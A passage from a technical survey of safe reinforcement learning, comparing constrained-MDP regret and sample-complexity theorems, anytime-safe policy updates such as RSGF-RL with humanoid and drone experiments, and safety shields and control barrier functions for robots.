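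Deciding whether any such policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel instead compute a lower bound on the probability of return by using the average transition probabilities and subtracting a penalty for uncertainty about them. This rules out some safe policies but accepts no unsafe ones, provided the initial distribution over environments is right. Their program handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells. The definition does not limit collisions as such, so a robot that scrapes along a wall and then drives home counts as safe.

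### Weak and strong regret

Without assumptions like these, violations are unavoidable, and a theorem can only limit how much they add up to. The total depends on whether the theorem allows error cancellation, in which safe episodes offset unsafe ones. If a learner runs the policies π₁ to π_K, one policy per episode, its *weak regret* for constraint violation is

Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − d ),

and its *strong regret* is

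Σₖ max( 0, C(πₖ) − d ).

In the earlier example with a limit of 25, the learner alternated between route A, which had a cost of 40, and route B, which had a cost of 10. The excess over the limit therefore alternated between +15 and −15.

| Episodes | Weak regret | Strong regret |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 15 |
| 100 | 0 | 750 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 7,500 |

A typical theorem shows that regret is *sublinear*, meaning that regret per episode tends to zero as K grows. In the table, weak regret is sublinear but strong regret is not, since it stays at 7.5 per episode. Theorems about primal-dual methods long covered only weak regret because the iterates of these methods tend to oscillate.

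Müller and colleagues gave the first computationally efficient primal-dual algorithm with a proof of sublinear strong regret in an unknown CMDP. The algorithm is model-based. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting how often each action in each state leads to each next state, and adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried. It then updates the policy and the multipliers with the regularised Lagrangian. With high probability, the strong regret after K episodes is at most a constant times K^0.93 for both the constraints and the reward.

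This is progress in principle, but the rate is very slow. The unrounded exponent is 13/14, so to halve the bound on the average excess, the learner needs about 16,000 (2¹⁴) times as many episodes. Methods based on linear programming have strong regret of order √K, so they need only four times as many. Primal-dual methods remain more popular because they need less computation in large problems.

A bound on strong regret also limits the number of bad episodes. If the positive excesses add up to 1,000, at most 200 episodes can exceed the limit by 5 or more. Under the theorem, the share of episodes that exceed the limit by any fixed amount therefore tends to zero. Müller and colleagues claim approximate safety in most episodes, not all. Training against a slightly lower limit makes most episodes strictly safe, but the guaranteed upper bound on the share of unsafe episodes then shrinks only in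 proportion to K^(−0.035), a factor that is still 0.62 after a million episodes.

In their simulations, the unregularised algorithm had lower weak regret, but the regularised one had lower strong regret. A paper that reports only weak regret could therefore recommend the algorithm that keeps breaking the limit.

### What is zero in a zero-violation theorem

Some theorems promise zero violation in an unknown environment. Many of them rely on a tightened limit. Suppose the true limit is 25, the learner trains against 24, and a theorem bounds its summed excess over 24 by 100√K. Measured against 25, each episode contributes one unit less, so the sum is at most

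100√K − K.

This bound rises to 2,500 after 2,500 episodes, falls back to zero after 10,000 and is negative after that. The weak regret is then at most zero, even if many early policies broke the limit, because later policies with a lower cost offset them.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses tightening in a model-based algorithm for finitely many states. Its measure of violation sums the excesses of all episodes and only then replaces a negative total with zero, so +15 in one episode and −15 in another still cancel. When the algorithm stops, it returns a mixture of all the policies it ran. "Zero violation" here means that, with high probability, the expected cost of this mixture is within the limit. The theorem does not guarantee this for the episodes during training or for any single policy in the mixture.

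Li and colleagues use "zero violation" in a much stronger sense, since it applies to every policy the learner runs. Their result requires the learner to know a safe policy beforehand. They also return one ordinary policy instead of a mixture. To do this, they average the policies' occupancy measures and compute the action probabilities from that average, which preserves the expected cost.

### Sample complexity and the Slater margin

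*Sample complexity* is the number of episodes a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy. Liu and colleagues derive it for two goals. In both, the expected reward has to be within ε of the best that a feasible policy can earn. *Relaxed feasibility* allows an expected cost of up to d + ε, while *strict feasibility* requires it to be at most d. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes are

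relaxed: SAH³/ε²  and  strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. Each step's reward and cost are between 0 and 1. The largest Slater margin, ζ, is the amount by which the safest policy stays below the limit.

The margin ζ affects the bound through the tightened limit. Suppose the learner lowers the limit d by Δ. Using the safest policy in a share Δ/ζ of episodes and the best feasible policy in the rest costs at most d − Δ, because the safest policy costs ζ less than d. This mixture loses at most HΔ/ζ in reward compared with the best feasible policy, because no episode can earn more than H. To keep this loss within ε/2, Δ can be at most ζε/(2H), the value Liu and colleagues choose. The learner therefore has to estimate costs to within roughly ζε/H instead of ε, and substituting ζε/H for ε in the relaxed formula gives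 the strict one.

Halving either ζ or ε therefore quadruples the number of episodes. Strict feasibility multiplies the number by H²/ζ² compared with relaxed feasibility. For episodes of 1,000 steps, this factor is 1,600 if the margin ζ is 25, and a trillion if it is 0.001.

With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 100 steps and ε = 1, even the relaxed number is about 10 billion episodes before constants, and with a margin of 10 the strict number is a trillion. Better algorithms cannot reduce these worst-case figures by much, because the relaxed number matches a lower bound for learning without any constraint. The strict number matches a lower bound for learners that can test any action in any state, which should be an easier situation.

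The dependence on ζ comes from requiring both near-optimal reward and strict feasibility. A designer who cares mainly about feasibility can run the relaxed version with a limit of d − ε, as long as ε is smaller than ζ. The returned mixture then meets the true limit after only about SAH³/ε² episodes, but it may lose up to about Hε/ζ in reward. The strict version also requires ζ as an input, so the designer needs to know how safe the safest policy is before learning begins.

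### Finding every unsafe action after finitely many trials

If a requirement allows no chance of damage, a single instance of damage proves that the action that caused it is unsafe. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) base a model-free method on this fact in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*. Their learner observes only whether damage occurs. It tries actions at random and permanently discards any that cause damage.

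At the fork, suppose the left corridor now causes a collision on 10% of trips and the right corridor never does. The robot makes ten trips to the left on average, the last of which ends in a collision, and never goes there again. For a collision risk of μ per trip, the expected number of trips is 1/μ. The robot never discards the right corridor, because a safe action cannot cause damage, so with probability one it ends up using only that corridor after a single collision. This guarantee does not cover the trips made before then.

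The designer cannot tell when this point has been reached. A corridor with a collision risk of one in 10,000 per trip has about a 90% chance of causing no collisions in 1,000 trips. Knowing a minimum risk for unsafe corridors solves this problem. For example, if every unsafe corridor causes a collision on at least 10% of trips, an unsafe corridor has less than a 0.1% chance of causing no collisions in 66 trips.

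In a full decision process, damage can occur several steps after the mistake. Castellano and colleagues therefore keep a table, which they call a *barrier function*, with an entry for each state-action pair. Every pair is presumed safe at first. The learner marks a pair as unsafe if the action causes damage or leads to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. Once the robot has marked every action at the end of a blocked corridor, it marks the step into that spot on a later visit, then the step before it, and so on back to the fork.

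The expected number of trials until the table is complete is at most of the order of

(L + 1) · (SA/ρ) · log(SA),

where ρ is the smallest transition probability above zero and L is the longest delay between an unsafe action and the first possible damage. The same bound applies to the *exposure*, the number of times the learner takes an unsafe action, whether or not damage follows. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose. Their navigation experiment had 28,224 pairs of states and actions. If ρ were 0.01 and L were 10, the bound would be about 320 million trials.

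The theorem also assumes that the learner can test any action in any state at any time. A simulator allows this, but a physical robot has to drive to a state before it can act there. In the experiment, a simulated robot learned the barrier from two million episodes of random driving, each of which ended with a collision or after 100 steps. Castellano and colleagues then used the table to restrict Q-learning, a standard model-free method that learns the value of each action. The restricted learner reached its goal in all 100 test runs at every stage. Ordinary Q-learning reached it in only 49 runs after 20,000 episodes, and in the same number after 50,000. This comparison doesn't count the two million episodes used to learn the barrier.

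Requiring zero risk also causes a problem when every action has some tiny chance of damage, for instance from a sensor fault, because the learner eventually discards them all. For choices without delayed effects, Castellano and colleagues offer a version that tolerates a stated risk. It discards an action only when the record of damage is much more likely under the tolerated risk than under a chosen lower risk. With a tolerated risk of 10%, a lower risk of 5% and an error allowance of 5%, it discards an action with a risk above 10% after at most about 146 trials on average. The chance that it wrongly discards an action with a risk of 5% or less is at most 5%. It guarantees neither outcome for risks between 5% and 10%. The learner therefore has more collisions than under a zero-risk requirement and may still lose some acceptable actions.

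For sequences of actions, one approach allows a fixed number of damaging events per run and tracks how many remain in the state. This turns the problem back into one with zero tolerance, now for exceeding the limit.

### The last policy without a transition model

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) combines model-free learning with a proven guarantee for the final policy under an expected-cost constraint, which none of the methods above does. Its algorithm fits a critic directly to the rollouts and adds a bonus for unfamiliar actions, so it needs no table of transition counts. It updates the multipliers with the regularised loop. The policy scores each action with a weighted sum of known features of the state and action and converts the scores into probabilities, so its number of parameters stays fixed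 however long training lasts.

Their main case is the *linear CMDP*, in which transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear functions of known features. With high probability, the last policy's loss of reward and its constraint violation are both at most of the order of

ε + H^(5/3) · ξ^(−1/3) · e^(1/3).

Here ε is the chosen accuracy, ξ is the Slater margin, and e is the error from fitting each policy update with the available features. Running more episodes reduces ε but not e. With 100 steps, a margin of 10 and a fitting error of only 0.001, the last term is 100, the maximum cost of an episode. Reducing it to 1 would require a fitting error of one billionth. The term is zero if the features can represent every update exactly, as they can when the policy has a separate parameter for each state and action.

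The number of episodes depends on the number of features and not on the number of states, which is the main advance over the result of Müller and colleagues. If the fit is exact and the learner reuses data from all earlier policies, the number grows in proportion to

H¹⁶/(ξ⁶ε⁶).

Halving the margin or the permitted error thus requires 64 times as many episodes. Tran and colleagues calculate that the earlier analysis requires a number of episodes proportional to ε⁻¹⁴, so halving the error there requires 16,384 times as many. But for episodes of 100 steps, H¹⁶ is 10³². The theorem shows that model-free learning can reach a nearly feasible last policy, but it gives no realistic estimate of how long this takes.

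The theorem also allows the last policy to violate the constraint slightly, and it does not guarantee that earlier policies satisfy it. In a test on a small artificial linear CMDP, the regularised method oscillated much less than the unregularised one over 15,000 updates. This result agrees with the theory, but the test problem is very different from a robot task.

### Finite tables, linear features and neural networks

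The theorems differ in the environments they cover and in what the learner needs to know.

| Work | Transition probabilities | States | Known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | given | finite | safe starting states, smoothness |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | given as a distribution | finite | that distribution |
| Li and colleagues | estimated | finite | a safe policy and its costs |
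| Müller and colleagues | estimated | finite | size of the Slater margin |
| Liu and colleagues | estimated | finite | size of the Slater margin |
| Castellano and colleagues | not needed | finite | nothing, but any state must be open to testing |
| Tran and colleagues | not needed | linear features or similar structure | features, size of the Slater margin |

A designer can turn a continuous problem into a finite table by rounding each measurement, but the table grows quickly. Six sensor readings with 20 levels each give 64 million states. Rounding also merges different situations into one state, and the theorems for finite tables do not account for the resulting error.

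No theorem in the table covers the neural networks that PPO-Lagrangian and CPO train. Tran and colleagues come closest by extending their result from linear critics to more general families of functions. However, the family must contain the exact result of looking one step ahead from any bounded function of the next state, which a designer cannot verify for a neural network on a robot. The number of episodes also depends on a measure of the family's complexity, and the policy still has to use weighted sums of fixed features. Tran and colleagues leave neural networks for both policy and critic, as well as continuous actions such as wheel speeds, to future work.

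Tran and colleagues also describe two other recent lines of work that prove convergence of the last iterate for general parameterised policies, which include neural networks. Those proofs assume that gradient steps estimated from the current policy's rollouts make progress towards the global optimum, and they do not explicitly address exploration. At the fork, a policy that never turns left collects no data about the left corridor, so its gradient estimates cannot show whether that corridor is clear.

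## Updates that keep each policy within the limit with high probability

A policy-gradient method can start from a known safe policy, move the network's parameters a short distance at each update, and bound how much the expected cost can rise over that distance. This avoids having to judge untried actions one by one. If the rise is always smaller than the margin left below the limit, every policy along the way satisfies the constraint. Researchers call such methods *anytime* safe, because one can stop training at any point and keep the current policy.

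### Log barriers

A log-barrier method adds a term to the reward that falls without bound as the cost approaches its limit. For a policy with parameters θ and one constraint, it maximises

R(θ) + η · log(d − C(θ)),

where η is a small positive weight. The gradient of this expression is

∇R(θ) − [η/(d − C(θ))] · ∇C(θ),

so the barrier acts like a Lagrange multiplier equal to η divided by the margin. With η = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the price of a unit of cost is 0.02 when the cost is 20, and 1 when the cost is 24.9. In the earlier example with routes A and B, the optimal multiplier is 0.2, so the barrier method settles at a margin of 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The robot then has an expected cost of 24.5 and gives up 0.1 units of reward.

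A gradient step of fixed size can still jump over the barrier. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2022), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore proposed LB-SGD, which adapts the step size to the margin. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, analysed it for CMDPs. Let a be a lower confidence bound on the margin, b an upper confidence bound on the slope of the cost along the step, and M a bound on the curvature. The step is then no longer than

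a / (√(Ma) + 2b).

Over this distance, slope and curvature together can use up at most half of a, so the next policy still has some margin.

Ni and Kamgarpour prove that, with high probability, every iterate is feasible and the last one earns close to the best possible reward. The number of samples grows as ε⁻⁶, where ε is the permitted loss of reward, so halving ε takes 64 times as many. The best comparable method needs a number of samples that grows only as ε⁻⁴, but it guarantees zero violation only on average over the iterates. The proof assumes a known starting policy that is within the limit by some margin, and that near the limit there is always a direction in which the cost falls at some minimum rate. Without the second assumption, the iterates can come exponentially close to the limit. Each halving of the margin multiplies by 16 the number of rollouts needed to estimate the barrier's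 gradient to the same accuracy.

The constants are also large. For one constraint, the number of rollouts per update grows as (1 − γ)⁻¹⁴, which is 10²⁸ when γ = 0.99. In a small grid world, LB-SGD kept its policies safe without step-size tuning. Two older methods also kept their policies safe, but only after the experimenters tuned the step sizes by hand.

### The RSGF-RL update

Robust safe gradient flow leaves the reward unchanged but restricts each policy update. Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés introduced this update for a single constraint in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In *Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (2025), they extended it to several constraints and to data from earlier policies, and named the algorithm RSGF-RL. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues adapted it to PPO and to real robots.

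Let g(θ) = C(θ) − d be the excess cost, which is negative or zero for a feasible policy. At each update, the algorithm finds the direction ξ that solves

minimise ½‖ξ − ∇R(θ)‖²  subject to  α·g(θ) + ∇C(θ)·ξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0,

and then moves the parameters to θ′ = θ + hξ, where h is the step size. It thus follows the reward gradient as closely as the constraint allows. The allowed directions form a ball centred at −∇C(θ)/β, and the solution is the point of this ball nearest to the reward gradient. A closed formula gives that point, so the update is cheap even for a large network.

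The setting α controls how quickly the cost may approach the limit. Well below the limit, α·g(θ) is strongly negative, which allows steps that raise the cost. At the limit, α·g(θ) is zero, and the policy can only stay the same or move in a direction that lowers the cost. The setting β restricts long steps, because the cost may curve upwards along the way. With β = 0, the method reduces to the older safe gradient flow.

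When the constraint is active, the solution has the form

ξ = (∇R(θ) − u∇C(θ)) / (1 + βu),

where u ≥ 0 plays the part of a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm computes u afresh at every update, and a high u also shortens the step. Mestres and colleagues contrast this with primal-dual methods, which have to break the limit during training if their multiplier starts below its optimal value.

### Why exact gradients would preserve feasibility

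Suppose that the gradient of the cost changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. The cost after the step then satisfies

C(θ′) ≤ C(θ) + h∇C(θ)·ξ + (L/2)h²‖ξ‖².

The constraint on ξ, multiplied by h, limits the middle term to −αh·g(θ) − (βh/2)‖ξ‖². Substituting this gives

g(θ′) ≤ (1 − αh)·g(θ) − (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖².

If h is below β/L, the last term cannot be positive. If h is also below 1/α, the factor 1 − αh is positive, so an excess that is zero or negative cannot become positive. With αh = 0.05, a cost of 20 and a limit of 25, the next cost is at most 20.25, and each later update can use up at most 5% of the remaining margin.

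When a policy is infeasible, each update reduces its excess cost over the limit by at least 5%, as long as the small optimisation problem has a solution. A solution always exists for a feasible policy, but for an infeasible one it exists only if ‖∇C(θ)‖² ≥ 2αβ·g(θ), so the algorithm may have no allowed direction where the cost surface is flat. RSGF-RL then takes a step that only reduces the cost, much like CPO's recovery step.

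CPO's linearised cost constraint lacks the term with β, but the designer has to know L to set this term. Ni and Kamgarpour give a worst-case formula, L = 2/(1 − γ)², which applies if the cost per step is at most 1 and the first and second derivatives of the log-probability of an action are at most 1 in size. For γ = 0.99 this is 20,000, so with β = 1 the step size would have to be below 0.00005. The true curvature may be far smaller. As with CPO's bound, the worst case is very pessimistic for long horizons.

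With small enough steps, the exact iterates can converge only to Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. At such a point, no small change in the parameters increases the reward to first order without breaking the limit. This is a local condition, so a much better feasible policy may exist elsewhere.

### The safety guarantee with estimated gradients

A model-free learner must estimate the cost and both gradients from rollouts. In the off-policy paper, Mestres and colleagues state that enough rollouts make the next policy feasible with any chosen probability. The required number depends on the estimated margin and the length of the proposed step, and grows without bound as both approach zero.

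That result needs unbiased estimates, which PPO does not provide. The proof also has a weak point in its use of Hoeffding's inequality. The inequality bounds the chance that an average of bounded samples misses its mean by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, but the proof's tolerance comes from the same rollouts. In 2026, Mestres and colleagues fixed the tolerance before sampling and allowed for bias, but their proposition allows the cost to exceed the limit by a stated amount.

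The proposition uses the following quantities:

- N is the number of rollouts per update, and n is the number of network parameters.
- B bounds the size of the cost estimate from a single rollout, and G bounds each component of its cost-gradient estimate.
- ζ bounds the bias of the cost estimate, and ζ′ bounds the bias of each gradient component.
- ε is the tolerated sampling error, and q is the tolerated chance of failure per update.

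The required number of rollouts is

N ≥ max( 2B²·ln(4/q)/ε²,  2nG²·ln(4n/q)/ε² ).

Suppose that the first policy is feasible, the step sizes obey the two conditions above, and the small optimisation problem has a solution at every update. Then, with probability at least 1 − Kq, every policy over K updates satisfies C(θ) ≤ d + c̄, where

c̄ = ζ + ε + (√n·ζ′ + ε)² / (2α(β − Lh)).

The violation stays below a bound that depends on the bias and the sampling error, and more rollouts reduce only the part due to sampling. If the first policy is infeasible, the violation decays towards the same bound.

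The last term comes from errors in the gradient. An error of size e can raise the cost by up to eh‖ξ‖, but the allowance for long steps subtracts (h/2)(β − Lh)‖ξ‖². The difference is at most he²/(2(β − Lh)) for any step length, so a larger β reduces the effect of the error. Each update adds at most this much to the excess and removes a fraction αh of it. The excess therefore levels off where the two balance, which is why α appears in the denominator. The probability that the guarantee fails, however, grows with the number of updates.

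The designer can keep the cost within the true limit, with the stated probability, by training against a limit that is lower by c̄. If c̄ is 3 and the true limit is 25, the designer trains against 22, and the cost stays at or below 22 + 3 = 25. The first policy then has to meet the limit of 22, and the designer has to know bounds on the bias and on L, since c̄ depends on them.

Even a small bias matters in a large network, because the formula multiplies it by √n. For example, if n = 100,000, α = 0.1, β = 1, ε = 0.1 and Lh is negligible, c̄ is 0.15 without bias. A bias of 0.001 in each gradient component raises c̄ to about 0.97, and extra rollouts cannot bring it below 0.5.

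The proposition covers every policy up to update K, including the last, but the matching result on reward is weaker. It shows that the iterates repeatedly come close to satisfying the KKT conditions, but doesn't guarantee that the last one does. Earlier, in 2025, Mestres and colleagues proved that the whole sequence converges to the set of KKT points with probability one if the estimation error vanishes as training goes on, which in practice requires collecting ever more rollouts per update.

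### How many rollouts the guarantee needs

Consider a policy with 100,000 parameters, gradient samples bounded by 1, an error of 0.1, and 99% confidence over 1,000 updates. The allowance per update is q = 0.01/1,000 = 10⁻⁵, so

N ≥ 2 × 100,000 × ln(4 × 10¹⁰)/0.1² ≈ 490 million rollouts per update.

A physical robot with ten-second episodes would need about 155 years for a single update, nearly all of it to estimate the gradient. Estimating the cost alone would take about 2,600 rollouts if B is 1.

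| Change to the example | Rollouts per update |
|---|---|
| none | 490 million |
| 99.9% confidence instead of 99% | 530 million |
| 10,000 parameters instead of 100,000 | 44 million |
| error of 0.01 instead of 0.1 | 49 billion |
| gradient samples bounded by 10 instead of 1 | 49 billion |

The number of samples required grows much faster with the desired accuracy than with the desired confidence. The bound of 1 on the gradient samples is optimistic. If the cost per step and the derivatives of the log-probabilities are at most 1, the 2025 formula for unbiased estimates allows gradient samples with values up to about 10,000 when γ = 0.99 and episodes last 1,000 steps. The number of samples required would then be 100 million times as large.

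The required number of rollouts depends on the number of parameters because the proof bounds the error of each gradient component separately and then combines these bounds. Ni and Kamgarpour use an inequality for whole vectors that does not contain the number of parameters. If the gradient from each rollout had a length of at most 1, that inequality would require only about 10,000 rollouts in this example. But a gradient with 100,000 components of size 1 has a length of 316, and the advantage then disappears. Clipping long gradients would reduce their length but increase bias.

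Another way to save rollouts is to reuse those from earlier policies. The 2025 algorithm weights each old rollout by the probability of its actions under the new policy divided by their probability under the old one. This keeps the average unbiased, but a few rollouts can dominate it. In the general bound, the weight of one rollout can reach ν^−(T+1), where ν is the smallest probability that any policy gives to any action. With ν = 0.1, this is ten billion after ten steps. Mestres and colleagues also derive a tighter bound that depends on how far apart the two policies are, so rollouts from very recent policies can still be useful.

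### Experiments on a humanoid and a drone

In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues used the update to check PPO's steps. PPO proposes new parameters, and if the change satisfies the estimated constraint, the algorithm accepts it unchanged. If not, the algorithm takes the nearest allowed direction and halves that step up to four times if the policy would change too much. A learned cost critic helps estimate the cost gradient.

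They trained a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, on three simulated tasks with ten-second episodes, and a Crazyflie, a small quadcopter, on a fourth.

| Task | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Walking | base of the body at least 0.67 m high, roll within 0.35 rad, pitch within 0.5 rad, centre of pressure inside the area spanned by the feet |
| Squatting | base at least 0.4 m high |
| Crawling | base and head at most 0.2 m high |
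| Drone flight | at least 0.1 m from obstacles and from the edge of the arena |

The drone had to fly to a hover target that changed every five seconds, while some obstacles moved at random and others came towards it. Each training curve shows the average of five runs with different random seeds, along with the share of episodes with at least one violation.

On all three humanoid tasks, RSGF-RL had fewer violations than plain PPO trained on the same reward. On the walking task, it eventually earned a comparable reward. Plain PPO is a weak baseline because it had no penalty for breaking the constraint, although its walking reward favoured an upright posture and a normal base height. On the squatting task, which had stronger baselines, RSGF-RL was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than PPO-Lagrangian at a very similar reward.

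On the squatting task, PPO with a well-chosen fixed penalty on unsafe states did about as well as RSGF-RL. Mestres and colleagues object that the right penalty weight depends heavily on the task and that nobody knows it in advance, which is the usual difficulty with fixed penalties. But RSGF-RL also has settings to choose. One of them, α, was 0.00002 for the humanoid and 5,000 times larger, 0.1, for the drone. Mestres and colleagues report that the drone needed little tuning. RSGF-RL's advantage over a penalty is therefore convenience, and the squatting results do not show that it reaches a better balance of reward and safety.

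On the drone task, PPO also received penalties for entering an obstacle's safety margin, for being on course to enter it within half a second, and for collisions. It still achieved a higher return by flying less safely, and larger penalties made its training unstable. RSGF-RL kept the violation rate low throughout training and achieved a comparable return.

The policies were trained in simulators that randomly varied friction, delays, disturbances and sensor errors, and then ran on the physical robots without further training. In the hardware demonstrations, the humanoid stayed within its height limits when crawling and squatting, whereas under the PPO policies it did not. The drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside the arena. These runs show that the transfer can work, but they do not measure how often it fails. Because all training took place in simulation, an unsafe intermediate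 policy could not have damaged a robot.

### Assumptions that the experiments do not meet

Mestres and colleagues themselves list where the experiments depart from the theory:

1. *Rollouts.* Each update used far fewer rollouts than the proposition requires. In the squatting task it used 4,096, about 120,000 times fewer than in the example above.
2. *Step size.* The steps were longer than the convergence theorem allows.
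3. *Bias.* The estimates relied on learned critics, on several optimiser steps in place of a single gradient, and on a policy gradient without its discount weights. Each of these adds bias, and no tight figures exist for its size.
4. *A changing limit.* The height limit for crawling fell from 0.3 m to 0.2 m during training. The safety proposition applies only to stretches of training with a constant limit.
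5. *Unbounded actions.* The policies drew their actions from bell curves, which have no largest value, so the gradient samples were not bounded. Cutting off extreme actions and observations would fix this, and the authors expect no loss of performance.

They also concede that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they measured. The squatting task used α = 0.00002 and β = 1. Even if the estimates were unbiased, 490 million rollouts per update kept the error at 0.1, and Lh were negligible, c̄ would be about 250, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100. Over the experiment's roughly 6,000 updates, the sharper version of the bound gives an excess of about 15. The constraint was meant to keep the chance of a violation at 10% per episode, which corresponds to a discounted cost of about 0.02. If the first policy was infeasible, the bound guarantees only that training removes about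 6% of its excess.

The proposition also assumes complete, independent episodes, but the program collected segments of 24 or 32 steps and counted no costs after a segment ended. For squatting, a segment covers less than half a second, so if an action makes the robot fall a second later, the cost estimated from that segment does not include the fall.

The drone task's larger α reduces c̄ to 0.15 under the same favourable assumptions. However, the task's constraint allows a discounted cost of only about 0.005, so tightening the limit by 0.15 would require a negative cost, which no policy can achieve. Reducing c̄ to 0.005 would take more than 200 billion rollouts per update, and even then the tightened limit would be zero.

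## Safety filters that override the policy's actions

The methods described so far try to train a policy that satisfies the constraint. A *safety filter* leaves the policy unchanged and checks each action before the robot carries it out. At every time step, the policy proposes an action, such as a pair of wheel speeds, and the filter uses the current state to check whether the robot could still avoid violating the constraint after taking it. If not, the filter replaces the action, often with the safe action closest to it.

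*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement post-shielding. In pre-shielding, the filter instead gives the policy a list of permitted actions, and the policy picks one. PPO and several other algorithms have versions that accept such a list.

### Why the guarantee holds for an untrained policy

Let K be a set of states in which the robot touches nothing. Suppose that every state in K has at least one action that is certain to keep the robot in K, and that the filter allows only such actions. A robot that starts in K then stays in K at every step. Control engineers call such a set *forward invariant*. The guarantee holds for any policy, including a network with random weights or one trained to hit the obstacles. It establishes a state-wise constraint with certainty, whereas the theorems for CPO and the Lagrangian methods concern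 expected costs.

K has to be smaller than the set of all contact-free states. A robot moving at full speed towards a wall ten centimetres away has not touched it yet, but can no longer stop in time. Whether a state belongs to K depends on the effects of the robot's actions there, so every filter needs some source of information about those effects.

The guarantee covers the policy and the filter together. Because the filter prevents collisions during training, the policy may never learn to avoid them, so removing the filter afterwards can leave an unsafe controller. Könighofer and colleagues also warn that a filter can interfere with learning. If the policy proposes one action and the robot executes another, the algorithm should credit the reward to the executed action.

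### Shields computed from an abstract model

A *shield* is a filter that a program computes in advance from a simplified model and a formal statement of what must never happen. Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a wall. The model divides the corridor into cells and gives the robot a speed from 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step, the robot can change its speed by at most 1, and it then moves at the new speed. If it is moving, it may also slide one cell further. The wall is at distance 0.

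The program treats this as a game against an opponent that decides when the robot slips. It first marks the states at distance 0 or less. It then marks every state from which the opponent can force the robot into a marked state, whatever the robot does, and repeats this step until no new states are marked.

At speed 3, the robot's safest action is to brake to speed 2, but if it slips, it still moves three cells. The first pass therefore marks states within three cells of the wall at speed 3 and, by the same reasoning, within two cells at speed 2. The second pass marks states four or five cells away at speed 3, because braking there can leave the robot at speed 2 with only one or two cells left. From six cells away at speed 3, the robot can always stop. The unmarked states form K. When the robot is eight cells from the wall at speed 2, the shield lets it keep its speed but blocks acceleration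 to speed 3, because a slip would then leave it four cells from the wall at speed 3, which is a marked state.

If the model is correct, a shielded robot never reaches an unsafe state during training or deployment. If the model leaves out slipping, four cells appear to be enough to avoid a collision at speed 3, but a single slip then makes a collision unavoidable. The shield also needs accurate information about the current state. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly.

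One demonstration applied a shield to a simulated delivery drone in a grid with buildings and a second drone. The second drone was modeled as actively trying to collide, so the guarantee held whatever it did. The shielded learner never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded one needed. The unshielded learner eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

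If every action carries some small risk, the designer can use a probabilistic shield. It allows an action if, assuming the robot acts as safely as possible afterward, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next h steps is at most ε. But the shield makes the same assumption again at each step and doesn't account for the risk the robot has already taken, so the total risk can exceed ε.

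Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions over four steps. Action A is harmless, while action B causes a failure 10% of the time, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield allows B at every step, because the robot could always switch to A afterwards. A policy that takes B all four times fails with probability

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

The tolerance ε therefore does not limit the probability of a violation over the whole episode, as the δ of a chance constraint does. A filter that also counted past risks could keep the total risk within δ, but Könighofer and colleagues describe such filters as conservative and hard to compute.

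In another of their demonstrations, wind could push the drone into a building. Shields with a tolerance of 3% or 5% over 20 steps led to faster learning and more reward than no shield or a zero-tolerance shield. The zero-tolerance shield forced the drone to fly around the building instead of through the gap between two buildings.

### Control barrier functions

A table of cells is a poor fit for a robot with continuous speeds and positions. A *control barrier function* h describes the safe set with a formula instead, and is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside it. The filter requires

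dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a positive constant. Deep inside the safe set, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary, h is zero and must not fall at all. If the inequality holds at all times, h never drops below h(0)·e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative.

For a robot that drives straight at a wall, the distance x alone does not work as a barrier function, because its rate of change is the current speed, which the robot cannot alter instantly. A better choice subtracts the stopping distance:

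h = x − v²/(2b),

where v is the speed and b the strongest possible braking. If a is the acceleration, h changes at the rate −v − va/b, and the inequality becomes

a ≤ −b + αbh/v.

With b = 2 m/s², α = 1 per second and a speed of 2 m/s, the stopping distance is 1 m and the filter allows the following accelerations.

| Distance to the wall | h | Allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | at most +2 m/s² |
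| 3 m | 2 m | at most 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | at most −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 m | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

If the policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s² from a distance of 2 m, the filter replaces this with braking at 1 m/s², the nearest allowed value. If the policy proposes to brake at 1.5 m/s², the filter does not intervene. Full braking keeps h constant and therefore always satisfies the inequality, so at least one action is always permitted. Designers of more complicated robots have to prove this separately.

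*Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) explains why barrier methods usually need explicit equations of motion. If the control enters these equations linearly, the allowed controls lie on one side of a flat boundary, and a standard solver quickly finds the allowed control nearest to the one the policy proposed. Without the equations, the filter cannot locate the boundary this way.

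The theorem fails if the equations are wrong. If a wet floor halves the robot's maximum deceleration to 1 m/s², the filter still treats 2 m/s at 1 m from the wall as safe, but the robot needs 2 m to stop and hits the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

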